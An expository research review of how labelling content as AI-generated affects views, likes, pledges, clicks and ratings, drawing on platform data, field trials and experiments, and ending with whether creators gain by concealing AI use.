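### How selection can hide or reverse a penalty

Suppose a platform has 100 spectacular AI fantasy videos and 300 routine AI clips. Without a label, each fantasy video gets 20,000 views and each routine clip gets 5,000. A label reduces views by exactly 10% for both kinds. Only the rate at which creators label each kind varies in the table.

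| Fantasy videos labelled | Routine clips labelled | Average views, labelled | Average views, unlabelled | Apparent effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7,875 | 8,750 | −10% |
| 25% | 20% | 8,471 | 8,571 | −1% |
| 60% | 20% | 11,250 | 7,143 | +58% |
| 10% | 20% | 6,429 | 9,091 | −29% |

The simple comparison gives the right answer only in the first row, where creators label both kinds of video equally often. In the second row, a five-percentage-point difference in labelling rates almost completely hides the penalty. In the third row, labels appear to increase views greatly, although every labelled video has lost a tenth of its audience. In the last row, the penalty looks almost three times its real size.

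Real labelling rates differ by much more than five points. Stanusch and colleagues found labels on 53% of TikToks made entirely with AI imagery, but on only 17% of those that mixed AI imagery with ordinary footage. Someone who makes a fantasy film with AI may be proud of it and have no reason to hide the method, while a person who adds two AI pictures to a slideshow may not think of it as AI content, or may hope nobody notices.

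Labeling habits also vary between people and platforms. Kuipers found eight creators who posted on both TikTok and YouTube Shorts, and one of them had labels on almost all of their Shorts but almost none of their TikToks.

A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing labelled and unlabelled videos of the same kind. In the example, this recovers the 10% penalty in every row. Real videos also differ in ways that are harder to record, such as how funny they are, so matching on topic and length leaves some bias. Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts by the same creator helps more, but creators may still label their best AI work and leave the rest unlabelled.

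It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame disclosure for a drop in engagement that the content caused. Science Says gives the example of SheerLux, a fashion magazine that announced its new AI avatars in a video and got about half its usual engagement. Readers may have disliked the avatars themselves, in which case much of the loss was a reaction to the content.

### Why views are harder to interpret than likes

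Viewers decide whether to like a video, but the ranking system strongly affects how many people see it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, measured both on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. Four of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a short-video company. The researchers classified a video as AI-generated if its metadata showed that the creator had used the platform's own AI tools, and they matched AI videos with similar human-made ones.

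Viewers watched AI videos past the platform's minimum duration 7.6 percentage points less often than non-AI videos, and to the end 2.7 points less often, across 47,288 matched pairs of viewings. The ranking system also showed the typical AI video on 59 fewer screens in its first 31 days, across 178,854 matched pairs of videos, and the AI video got 90% of its exposure two days sooner.

Shi and colleagues also found that AI videos got less exposure when viewers had a weaker relative preference for them, which fits the feedback effect in the previous section. This result is about AI content rather than a visible label, so it is closer to a content penalty than a label penalty.

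Creators made up for the weaker interest by posting more. Over two months, those who had adopted the AI tools typically posted four more videos than matched creators who hadn't, and their total views were about the same. Comparing only totals per creator would therefore reveal no penalty.

Ranking also makes the loss of likes on TikTok harder to interpret, because likes per post depend on reach as well as on viewers' reactions. Under the simplified ranking rule in the previous section, a 1.5% drop in viewers' willingness to like a video reduces total likes by about 7%. The experiments suggest that viewers react to the label, but they can't show how much of the loss on TikTok comes from this reaction and how much the ranking system adds.

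Likes per view can also be misleading, because videos that spread widely reach more strangers, who usually like videos less often than followers do. The labelled TikToks in Kuipers' thesis had more views and slightly fewer likes per view, which could happen even if nobody minded the label.

### Trials on real platforms

Randomized trials on real platforms avoid most of these problems. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large field experiment on virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that promote products. The negative effects of disclosure reversed among people who had interacted with virtual influencers before. In that group, highly realistic characters with disclosure got more engagement than less humanlike ones. Reactions may therefore soften as audiences get used to AI characters, although people who already follow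 such characters probably like them more to begin with.

A trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, could separate a label penalty from a content penalty directly. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered a plan to assign 1,000 users at random to five groups of 200, with answers on 40 topics:

- human-written answers with no label
- AI-generated answers with no label
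- AI-generated answers labelled "AI-generated"
- AI-generated answers that a person has revised, labelled to show this
- AI-generated answers with references, also labelled to show this

The difference between the first two groups gives the content penalty, and the difference between the second and third gives the label penalty. The last two groups are harder to interpret because both the answers and the labels change. If the revised answers do better, readers may prefer the label's wording or the revised answers themselves.

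Deng and Qian planned to run the trial in April 2026, and the registry listed no results as of May. The trial may miss a loss as small as the one on TikTok. The registration gives 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest effect on credibility that the trial can detect, but by the usual formula, detecting an effect that small takes about 390 people per group. With 200 per group, the smallest detectable effect is closer to 0.28. The trial will also use new accounts with no history and no followers. This keeps the comparison fair, but readers have almost no bond with such accounts, so the trial could understate the damage if labels do harm mainly by weakening that bond.

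## What does disclosure cost when people are asked to click, buy or fund?

Liking a video is free and takes little effort, so the small loss of likes on TikTok may be a poor guide to what happens when people have to spend money or leave the page they are on. Researchers have measured larger losses in those cases, from about a quarter of a project's backers to perhaps two-fifths of an advertisement's clicks. However, an industry test of video ads found no loss. The results differ partly because some of the studies measured more than the effect of the label.

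### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects such as games, books and gadgets, usually in return for the finished product. On 29 August 2023, the site began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI, and it shows their answers on the project page under "Use of AI". In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) treated the rule as a natural experiment, an event that affected one group and not another without researchers arranging it.

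They collected 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. A project counted as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 132 keywords, such as "neural network" or "ChatGPT". About 15% of projects did, and the rest formed the comparison group. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the AI-related group's. In simplified form, the model is

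$$\ln(1+\text{funds}) = \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \beta_2\,\text{After} + \beta_3\,(\text{AI}\times\text{After}) + \text{controls},$$

where AI equals 1 for AI-related projects and After equals 1 for projects that ended under the new rule. The extra change for AI-related projects is $\beta_3$, which came out at −0.507. Since $e^{-0.507}$ is about 0.602, funds raised fell by 39.8%. The same calculation gives a 23.9% fall in the number of backers. AI-related projects also became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal, and on Kickstarter a creator who misses the goal gets nothing.

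For a project that would otherwise have raised $10,000 from 100 backers, this means about $6,000 from 76 backers. The average pledge falls from $100 to $79, so either the remaining backers gave less or the generous ones were more likely to leave.

The two groups followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which supports the method. But the estimate doesn't isolate the label's effect, because it compares different projects before and after the rule. AI tools spread quickly in the year after August 2023. If some of the new users launched hastily made projects, funding for AI-related projects would have fallen even without disclosure. Backers may also have become warier of AI in general.

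Another problem is that the keyword group appears to include many projects that disclosed nothing, which probably makes the estimated effect of disclosure too small. Only 1,220 projects disclosed AI use, 1,185 of them in the keyword group. If 15% of the projects that ended under the rule were AI-related, the group had about 3,060 projects, and fewer than two in five disclosed AI use. The others may have ignored the rule, or mentioned AI without using it.

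Wang and Liang therefore ran a second analysis on projects that did disclose. They matched each one with a similar project from before the rule, and did the same for a control group of projects that didn't disclose. In this sample of 4,880 projects, funds fell by about 63% and backers by about 47%. But the matching used only recorded characteristics, and the earlier projects may not have used AI. So the 63% may include a penalty for the AI content itself, as well as any differences between creators who use AI and those who don't.

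### How the wording changed the loss

Kickstarter creators describe their AI use in their own words, so Wang and Liang could also compare different kinds of disclosure. They used a language model to rate how central AI was to the project's output, how specific the disclosure was, and how personal and honest it sounded. A separate program scored how positive its tone was.

They then ran four online experiments, one for each feature. Participants read about a real Kickstarter project with either its original AI statement or a version that ChatGPT had rewritten to change the feature being tested. Participants then rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

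| Feature of the disclosure | Funds raised on Kickstarter, compared with disclosures without the feature | Willingness to pledge, with and without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the output | −55% | 1.9 and 4.6 |
| Specific explanation | +117% | 4.8 and 3.2 |
| Personal, honest tone | +104% | 4.3 and 2.7 |
| Very positive tone | −40% | 3.2 and 4.6 |

Suppose the travel creator is raising money for a photo book. The disclosure "I took every photograph myself and used AI to remove passers-by from six of them" should raise more money than "AI tools assisted with some images", although both describe the same work. A statement that enthusiastically promotes her use of AI would probably raise less than either.

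The experiments suggest this happens because people think less of the creator. When AI did most of the work, participants' rating of the creator's competence fell from 5.8 to 2.6. A gushing tone had little direct effect on that rating, but it made people suspect "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, and those who suspected it had a lower opinion of the creator. The drop in competence ratings resembles the TikTok finding that viewers think creators who use AI put in less effort.

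The Kickstarter percentages don't show how much a creator would gain by rewriting a disclosure statement, because someone who explains their AI use carefully has probably planned the project carefully too. Wang and Liang got similar results after accounting for the writing style of the rest of the page, but they couldn't account for everything that makes a project attractive.

The experiments avoid this problem but are small. The main analysis covers 266 of the 318 people recruited, or about 33 for each version of a statement. Every version disclosed AI use, so the experiments can't show the effect of disclosure itself. The largest effect came from how big a part AI was said to have played, and a creator whose AI tools made most of the work can't honestly make that part sound minor by rewording the statement.

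### When AI ads get more clicks until someone labels them

An advertising study by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, researchers at New York University and Emory University, comes closer to separating the effect of the label from that of the content. It compared ads made by human experts, expert-made ads modified with AI, and ads made entirely with AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully AI-made ads increased the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, by up to 19%, while modifying human ads with AI brought no significant gain. Disclosure reduced the click-through rate by 31.5%. The paper's abstract, which the consultancy Compass Lexecon reproduces in *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), gives the figure as "up to 31.5%".

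The 31.5% compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled human ads, not with the same AI ads unlabelled, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, gives the underlying rates from the field test, which ran ads for beauty brands on Google's network of websites and apps.

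| Ad | Clicks per 10,000 views |
|---|---|
| Made by human experts, no label | 373 |
| Made with AI, no label | 444 |
| Made with AI, labelled | 256 |

The first two rows differ only in content, and the AI content gained 19%. The last two rows differ only in the label, which lost 42%. The combined change is

$$1.19 \times 0.58 \approx 0.69,$$

or a loss of about 31%. In the terms used earlier, the content penalty was negative, because people preferred the AI-made ads, and the label penalty more than cancelled that advantage. An advertiser choosing between a human ad and a disclosed AI ad should expect to lose 31% of clicks by choosing AI. One who already has the AI ad and is deciding whether to label it has 42% at stake.

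The 42% figure assumes that the labelled rate is for fully AI-made ads. Dataïads also reports that disclosure hurt AI-modified ads, which did about as well as human-made ads when unlabelled. If the 256 clicks are an average for both kinds of AI ad, the label penalty is between 31% and 42%.

The field test recorded 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks across ten versions of the ads. If each version got an equal share, it had about 10,600 views and 400 clicks, and the true gain from AI content could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 33%. The loss from the label is large enough to distinguish from chance variation. Because the researchers decided which ads carried a label, the result doesn't depend on which advertisers choose to use AI or admit it. However, Google's delivery system may have shown the versions to different kinds of people, which could have skewed the results.

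Mobilo's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) reports that the advertising trade body IAB cited the 31.5% figure in August 2026 when it replaced blanket labelling in its guidelines with labels based on the risk of deception.

Other research suggests that the advantage of AI content is less consistent than the penalty for labeling it. *AI in disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion ad views on a display advertising platform, found that AI-generated images drew more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test in which people and AI made ads from the same briefs. On a measure that the research company Ipsos uses to predict short-term sales, the human ads averaged 11 points above the benchmark and the AI ads five below. AI did best with simple briefs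 about a product and was weaker at storytelling and emotion, which many creators depend on.

Viewers can recognize some AI imagery without a label, which could explain the result on images that look like AI. If so, an official label may do little further harm to an obviously artificial ad, and should matter most for AI work that people would otherwise take for human work. The result could also arise because images that look like AI are worse images.

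### AI influencers and expensive cars

The field experiment on virtual influencers supports the idea that surprise matters. It involved more than 1.8 million consumers, and the researchers varied how humanlike the character was and whether people learned that it was AI. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports that disclosure reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, particularly for highly realistic characters. Because the researchers controlled the disclosure, the reduction is an effect of the label itself.

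A three-second play requires only a brief pause, so some people must have moved on almost as soon as they noticed the disclosure. In a follow-up online experiment, the researchers traced the loss to violated expectations. People had taken the character for a real person and felt bad when they learned otherwise. A cartoonish character doesn't create that expectation. This would also explain why the loss reversed among people who were already familiar with virtual influencers, since they had less reason to be surprised.

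An AI label can increase enquiries about a product while reducing sales. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a randomized experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car marketplace, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses. When this summary was labeled "AI-Generated", the share of product-page visitors who requested a dealer appointment rose from 2.51% to 2.97%, but the share who bought the car fell from 0.10% to 0.05%. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases.

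Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers trusted the labelled summary more because they assumed AI had processed many reviews. That trust may have made the product's strengths seem worth investigating and its weaknesses too serious to ignore at checkout. If so, the label reduced sales by making the AI summary more credible, whereas the usual worry is that labels make AI content less credible.

The fall in purchases, from 70 without the label to 38 with it, is based on small numbers, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The marketplace supplied the summaries, so buyers weren't judging a creator's effort or honesty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that clicks can be a poor predictor of sales than that a labelled video would sell fewer cars.

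### The test that found no loss

MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed video ads to 900 people in the United States. Four groups saw different AI labels and a fifth saw none. The company found no significant loss in brand choice, memory, liking, brand attitude or perceived production quality, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Marketing Dive gives these results:

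| Label | Realized the ad was AI-generated | Liked the ad | Positive attitude to the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |

MediaScience has a commercial interest in the result. It ran the study with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute at Adelaide University and with MediaPet, its own AI video platform, whose customers would presumably welcome a finding that labels are harmless. The design therefore deserves close scrutiny, but it does compare labelled and unlabelled ads directly, so advertisers' choices about AI don't confound the comparison.

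The biggest problem is that many people didn't take in the labels. Even with text on the screen throughout, only 49% realized that the ad was AI-generated, compared with 36% who guessed it without a label. The most visible label therefore informed only about 13 more people in every 100. About eight of those 13 would otherwise have liked the ad, so if all 13 had turned against it, liking would have fallen by about eight points. With about 180 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly ten points to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed that drop.

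With groups this small, the seven-point drop in liking with the icon and the similar rise with text could also easily be due to chance. MediaScience's results are compatible with no label penalty, but also with one as large as the loss of clicks in the NYU and Emory study.

The outcomes also differ, since someone can enjoy a labelled ad and still be less inclined to click on it, which requires giving the advertiser some time and trust. Answers about AI ads also depend heavily on the question. Mobilo cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which 62% of US adults found it unacceptable for businesses to use AI to create people or voices. In a survey by FreeWheel, an advertising technology company, only about 10% of viewers who had seen an AI-made ad found it off-putting. Gallup asked about a general practice, while FreeWheel asked about a particular ad and has a commercial reason to report that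 viewers don't mind AI ads.

The type of content probably matters too. A viewer who likes a snack brand loses little from learning that AI made its commercial, because the snack tastes the same. A Kickstarter backer pays in advance for something a particular person has promised to make, so doubts about that person's competence are also doubts about whether the money is well spent. AI-generated people raise a different concern. In the MediaScience study, 60% of participants wanted disclosure when AI simulates humans, but only 21% wanted it for colouring and lighting. So a creator who sells a course with a realistic AI presenter may lose more by disclosing than one who used AI to correct the colours in a product video.

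## Do audiences rate work and its maker lower when AI use is disclosed?

People who learn that AI made a story or personal post usually rate it lower than people who believe a human made it, and the main reason seems to be that it feels less authentic. Disclosure weakens factual arguments much less. Experimental results are mixed on whether creators are penalized less when AI only assisted them, and there is little sign so far that the penalty on creative work is fading.

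### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Each participant read a poem or a piece of fiction, and the researchers told some that an AI model had written it and others that a person had. Both groups read the same texts, so the lower ratings for work labeled as AI-written are due to the label alone.

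*The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports that disclosure lowered ratings by an average of 0.327, almost certainly measured in points on a seven-point scale. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes ratings from 1 to 7. The drop was also reported as 6.2% and as 0.24 standard deviations, which implies a typical rating of about 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, both plausible for that scale.

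The effect is small but consistent. If you randomly pick one reader who thinks AI wrote the text and one who thinks a person did, the first will give the lower rating only about 57% of the time. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

Telling readers that AI had written a story lowered its ratings even when the story had won a competition and was presumably written without AI. Raj and colleagues tested five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition, published between 2018 and 2022, and ratings fell by 0.39 points, slightly more than the average. They ran this check because most of the texts came from ChatGPT, and the disclosure might have given readers an excuse to criticize weak writing.

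Raj and colleagues also spent much of the project trying to make the penalty go away.

| What they changed | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First- or third-person narration, poetry or prose, emotional tone | No consistent effect |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | None |
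| Articles about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities | None |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and other human traits | Larger in one experiment, no effect in four others |
| Describing the AI as a tool that a person used | No reliable improvement |

The isolated results for aliens and humanized AI are probably due to chance, since a few of so many comparisons will look significant even if there is no real effect. The result for the articles is more informative, because they raised readers' opinion of what AI can do, yet readers marked the AI-labelled stories down just as much. So the penalty doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI is bad at writing.

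The pattern is similar for pictures. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis, also found negative effects, but they were small.

### The authenticity explanation

Raj and colleagues think disclosure hurts because it makes writing seem less authentic, or roughly, less like a genuine expression of somebody's experience. In eight of the experiments they asked readers how authentic the text seemed, then used a mediation analysis to split the penalty into a part that runs through those answers and a part that doesn't:

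$$-0.327 \approx \underbrace{-0.292}_{\text{through authenticity}} + \underbrace{(-0.034)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

About 89% of the penalty runs through authenticity, and the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned the disclosure, but not how authentic each reader found the text. A reader who likes a story less after hearing that AI wrote it may give it lower marks on every question, including the one about authenticity. In that case, perceived authenticity would statistically account for the penalty without causing it. In some of the experiments, perceived effort, humanness or emotional response could also account for the whole penalty.

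Still, of the measures the researchers tested, the evidence is strongest that authenticity explains the penalty. It accounted for the penalty in every experiment that included it, and it still predicted ratings after they controlled for the other measures. It also fits the TikTok finding that viewers think creators who use AI put in less effort, because a post that took no work may seem less sincere. A stronger test would keep the AI label the same and vary authenticity, for example by telling half the readers about the real event behind a story.

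### Does it help if AI only assisted?

Many creators use AI to improve something they made themselves. Experiments on creative writing suggest that disclosing this lowers ratings about as much as disclosing that AI did everything. When Raj and colleagues told readers that a person had written one of the prize-winning stories using an AI model, ratings fell by 0.390 points, compared with 0.393 when they credited AI alone.

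Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer found the opposite in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), the Copenhagen study mentioned earlier. They showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one online experiment and 371 in another, with labels that described the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels reduced how people felt about the posts and how willing they were to interact with them. Copenhagen Business School gives these figures for the loss of emotional engagement, in percentage points, compared with the human-created label:

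| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | −24 | −46 |
| Rational, such as facts about a new product | −13 | −27 |

The "AI-enhanced" label had about half the negative effect of the "AI-generated" label on both types of post. The effect was nearly twice as large for emotional posts as for rational ones, which makes sense if people follow creators partly for human contact. An AI label should therefore hurt the travel creator less on a packing list than on a post about a sunset she says moved her.

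The loss shrank by about 13 points when people saw an emotional post before learning that AI had enhanced it. Late disclosure didn't help fully AI-generated posts. Wessel suggests that people who learn late that a post was entirely AI-generated may feel deceived, while a person's contribution to an enhanced post is still obvious.

The two studies may conflict because they described AI assistance differently. "AI-enhanced" implies that a person made the original. "Using an AI model" could mean that the writer had AI correct the punctuation or generate the whole story from a one-line prompt, and readers may assume the latter. Sahebi and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which people doubted headlines labelled AI-generated because they assumed that no human had been involved.

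In an earlier experiment, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people wrote essays or stories alone, with ChatGPT polishing their drafts, or starting from a ChatGPT draft. Disclosing that AI had polished the text lowered essay ratings little or not at all and story ratings slightly. Disclosing that AI had written the draft lowered ratings much more.

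People's opinion of the maker also depends on how much the AI did and on the setting. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 people read a message in favour of remote work from somebody called JT. The researchers then told them how JT had produced it and asked them to rate how trustworthy JT seemed, from 1 to 7.

| How JT produced the message | Work email | Social media post |
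|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT wrote part and used AI to refine it | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

JT's rating barely fell when AI helped with an email, and the small difference could be chance. When AI helped with a social media post, the rating fell by about 0.8 points, more than half the drop when JT left everything to AI. People may expect polish at work and spontaneity on social media. If so, the common advice to reassure audiences that AI "only helped" will work less well for creators than for office workers.

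The same participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use 5.4 out of 7. When asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text, they answered 4.2 on average, slightly more positive than neutral. Yet they trusted JT less when they learned about the AI. Surveys that ask people how they would react to a label are therefore likely to understate the penalty.

### Arguments lose less than stories

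In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether disclosing AI use makes an argument less persuasive. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Everyone then read an AI-generated argument for the policy and gave their opinion again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the argument, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

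The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.0, so even the largest plausible loss is less than a fifth of the arguments' effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. About 95% of the people shown the label believed it, so these results weren't due to people missing it. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human label.

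Readers can judge an argument about college sports by its evidence, whoever wrote it, but much of a grief story's appeal depends on someone having meant it. Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages relied on facts and logic, similarly expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal. The word "expert" in the label probably helped their messages too, and few creators could honestly add it.

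However, disclosure can also make factual content less credible. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, found that when a public health message disclosed AI use at the start, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less information. The disclosure didn't damage the credibility of the institution that sent the message. People may be more cautious about health advice than about policies they have no strong views on, or they may read less carefully once they know AI wrote the text.

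Many studies probably overstate what a creator gains by not disclosing AI use. Raj and colleagues compared AI authorship with human authorship, and Seeger and colleagues compared AI labels with a label that credited a human. But a creator who doesn't disclose AI use normally posts with no label, and some viewers will suspect AI anyway. In Gallegos and colleagues' policy experiment, 31% of the people shown an unlabelled message thought AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest weren't sure.

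Suppose that 31% of a story's readers already suspect AI and have marked it down accordingly. A label then affects only the other 69%, and the average penalty of 0.33 points becomes

$$0.69 \times 0.33 \approx 0.23.$$

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when art is unlabeled, people tend to believe that humans made the art they like, whatever its real source. Staying silent about AI use therefore probably benefits creators more when their work is good, because audiences will give them credit for it.

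### When people barely notice the label

Ratings and opinions take little effort to give, so it is useful to test whether disclosure also changes what people do. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 UK adults read an article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, then offered them a weekly newsletter. The article had either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a caption identifying the image's source.

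| Image | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

The AI label had practically no effect on sign-ups, but it also did little to inform people. Only about half of the people who saw the labelled AI image said it was AI-generated, and almost as many said the same about the real photograph.

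People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whether or not they were right. The label changed only about 6 in 100 people's minds about whether the image was AI-generated, so if that belief caused the whole difference, the label should have reduced sign-ups by about 0.6 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 5.5 points or more, so its result doesn't rule out a substantial penalty among people who notice the label.

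The belief may not have caused the difference, though. Adena and colleagues asked about the image after people had decided whether to sign up for the newsletter, and those who had enjoyed the article may have been more inclined to assume the image was real, as *Beauty Is Human* found with art. They therefore ran another analysis using only the changes in belief caused by the randomly assigned labels. Believing the image was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the news site, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected them.

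Raj and colleagues also offered 864 people another writing sample if they gave up a $0.10 bonus, and disclosure made no significant difference to how many accepted. This is weak evidence on whether people's behaviour differs from their ratings, because disclosure alone didn't significantly lower ratings in that experiment either. The larger losses of clicks and pledges described earlier make it unlikely that the penalty exists only in surveys. Whether a study finds a penalty probably depends more on whether people notice the label than on whether researchers measure ratings or behaviour.

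The short-video experiment that Lau describes is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because disclosure raised engagement even as it lowered perceived quality. The researchers, Chen, Wang and Hao, suggest that AI's novelty attracts people at first glance, but that they become more critical when they think about what they saw.

Participants who considered AI highly capable rated the video's quality higher when they knew AI had made it. However, creators won't necessarily get the same effect by convincing sceptics of AI's abilities. The failed articles in Raj and colleagues' experiments are evidence against that approach, and people who already admire AI may like AI content for other reasons.

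### Feelings, beliefs and the extent of AI use

The differences between these experiments match a broader pattern in research on how people respond to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. The overall estimate was −0.21 standard deviations, meaning people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans. The figures below use the same unit and come from the paper's results posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*.

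| Type of response | All studies | Studies since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Beliefs and judgments | −0.11 | 0.02 |

Disclosure worsens people's feelings about AI work more than their beliefs about it, and the story experiments and the policy experiment differ in roughly the same way. The aversion was much stronger when AI acted with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than when its role was limited (−0.05, which could be chance). That supports the studies in which disclosing AI assistance lowered ratings less than disclosing full generation. Studies that measured real behaviour found a slightly smaller effect than the others (−0.14 against −0.23), but the difference could easily be chance.

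Effects vary widely around these averages. The researchers estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2 to 0.8. Most of the results are also about things other than posts or art, such as robots, medical advice and investment algorithms. Only 18% concern entertainment and lifestyle.

### Is the penalty fading?

Zehnle and colleagues provide the best evidence that the penalty is shrinking. The average effect was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those since 2020, and the effect on beliefs and judgments disappeared. However, the latest studies they included date from 2023, when generative AI was still new to most people. Researchers also studied different products in different years, so the change may partly reflect which products they tested.

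Experiments on creative work don't show the same decline. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty persisted throughout their data collection, from March 2023 to June 2024, while AI tools were improving quickly and many people were trying them for the first time. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that everything about AI is "a moving target right now", and Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes the penalty's future as an open question. The Copenhagen experiments and the one about JT, both published in 2026, still found clear losses, but they used different content and questions from the earlier work, so comparing effect sizes wouldn't reveal a trend.

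Familiarity with AI could plausibly reduce the penalty for disclosure. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use makes people trust the discloser less, but they think this effect may shrink as the technology spreads, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The virtual influencer experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since people already familiar with virtual influencers didn't react negatively to disclosure.

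More AI content could also have the opposite effect for a while. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written content when they believe it is mixed with human work. Most social media feeds now mix the two. A label might matter less if nearly every post carried one, but while only some do, it sets a creator apart from competitors whose work viewers assume is human. Repeating the experiment with the prize-winning stories would be the most direct way to find out whether attitudes have changed, and this is feasible because Raj and colleagues have posted their materials online.

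## Does concealment pay better than honesty?

Creators who conceal AI use seem to do better than those who disclose it, as long as nobody finds out. If somebody does, people trust them less than if they had disclosed it from the start. Most of the experiments involve emails, work tasks and health posts, and they measure trust, so it is less certain how far the results apply to views and income.

### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

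A creator who says nothing about AI gains most if the audience assumes a human made the work. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people make this assumption about everyday messages. They asked 647 US adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, but the researchers gave four groups different information about them. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. The ratings below are standardized, so zero is the average across all participants.

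| What people knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it word by word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written it. Disclosing AI use lowered Alex's rating by 1.76 standard deviations compared with saying nothing, about seven times the average penalty in the experiments on creative writing. The penalty was larger partly because people were judging the sender rather than the text, and because the disclosure described the laziest possible use of AI. Creators who disclose lighter use should face a smaller penalty.

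Zhu and Molnar also estimated how suspicious people were when they knew that AI was a possibility. If their impression of Alex was a weighted average of the impressions for known human and known AI writing, the weight on AI was

$$p = \frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.39 - (-0.94)} \approx 0.2,$$

or 19.4% with unrounded figures. The researchers call this overly positive, since 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But somebody who used AI once in a fortnight wrote most of their messages without it, so 19.4% may not be far off for a single email. The complete lack of suspicion among people who heard nothing about AI is harder to defend.

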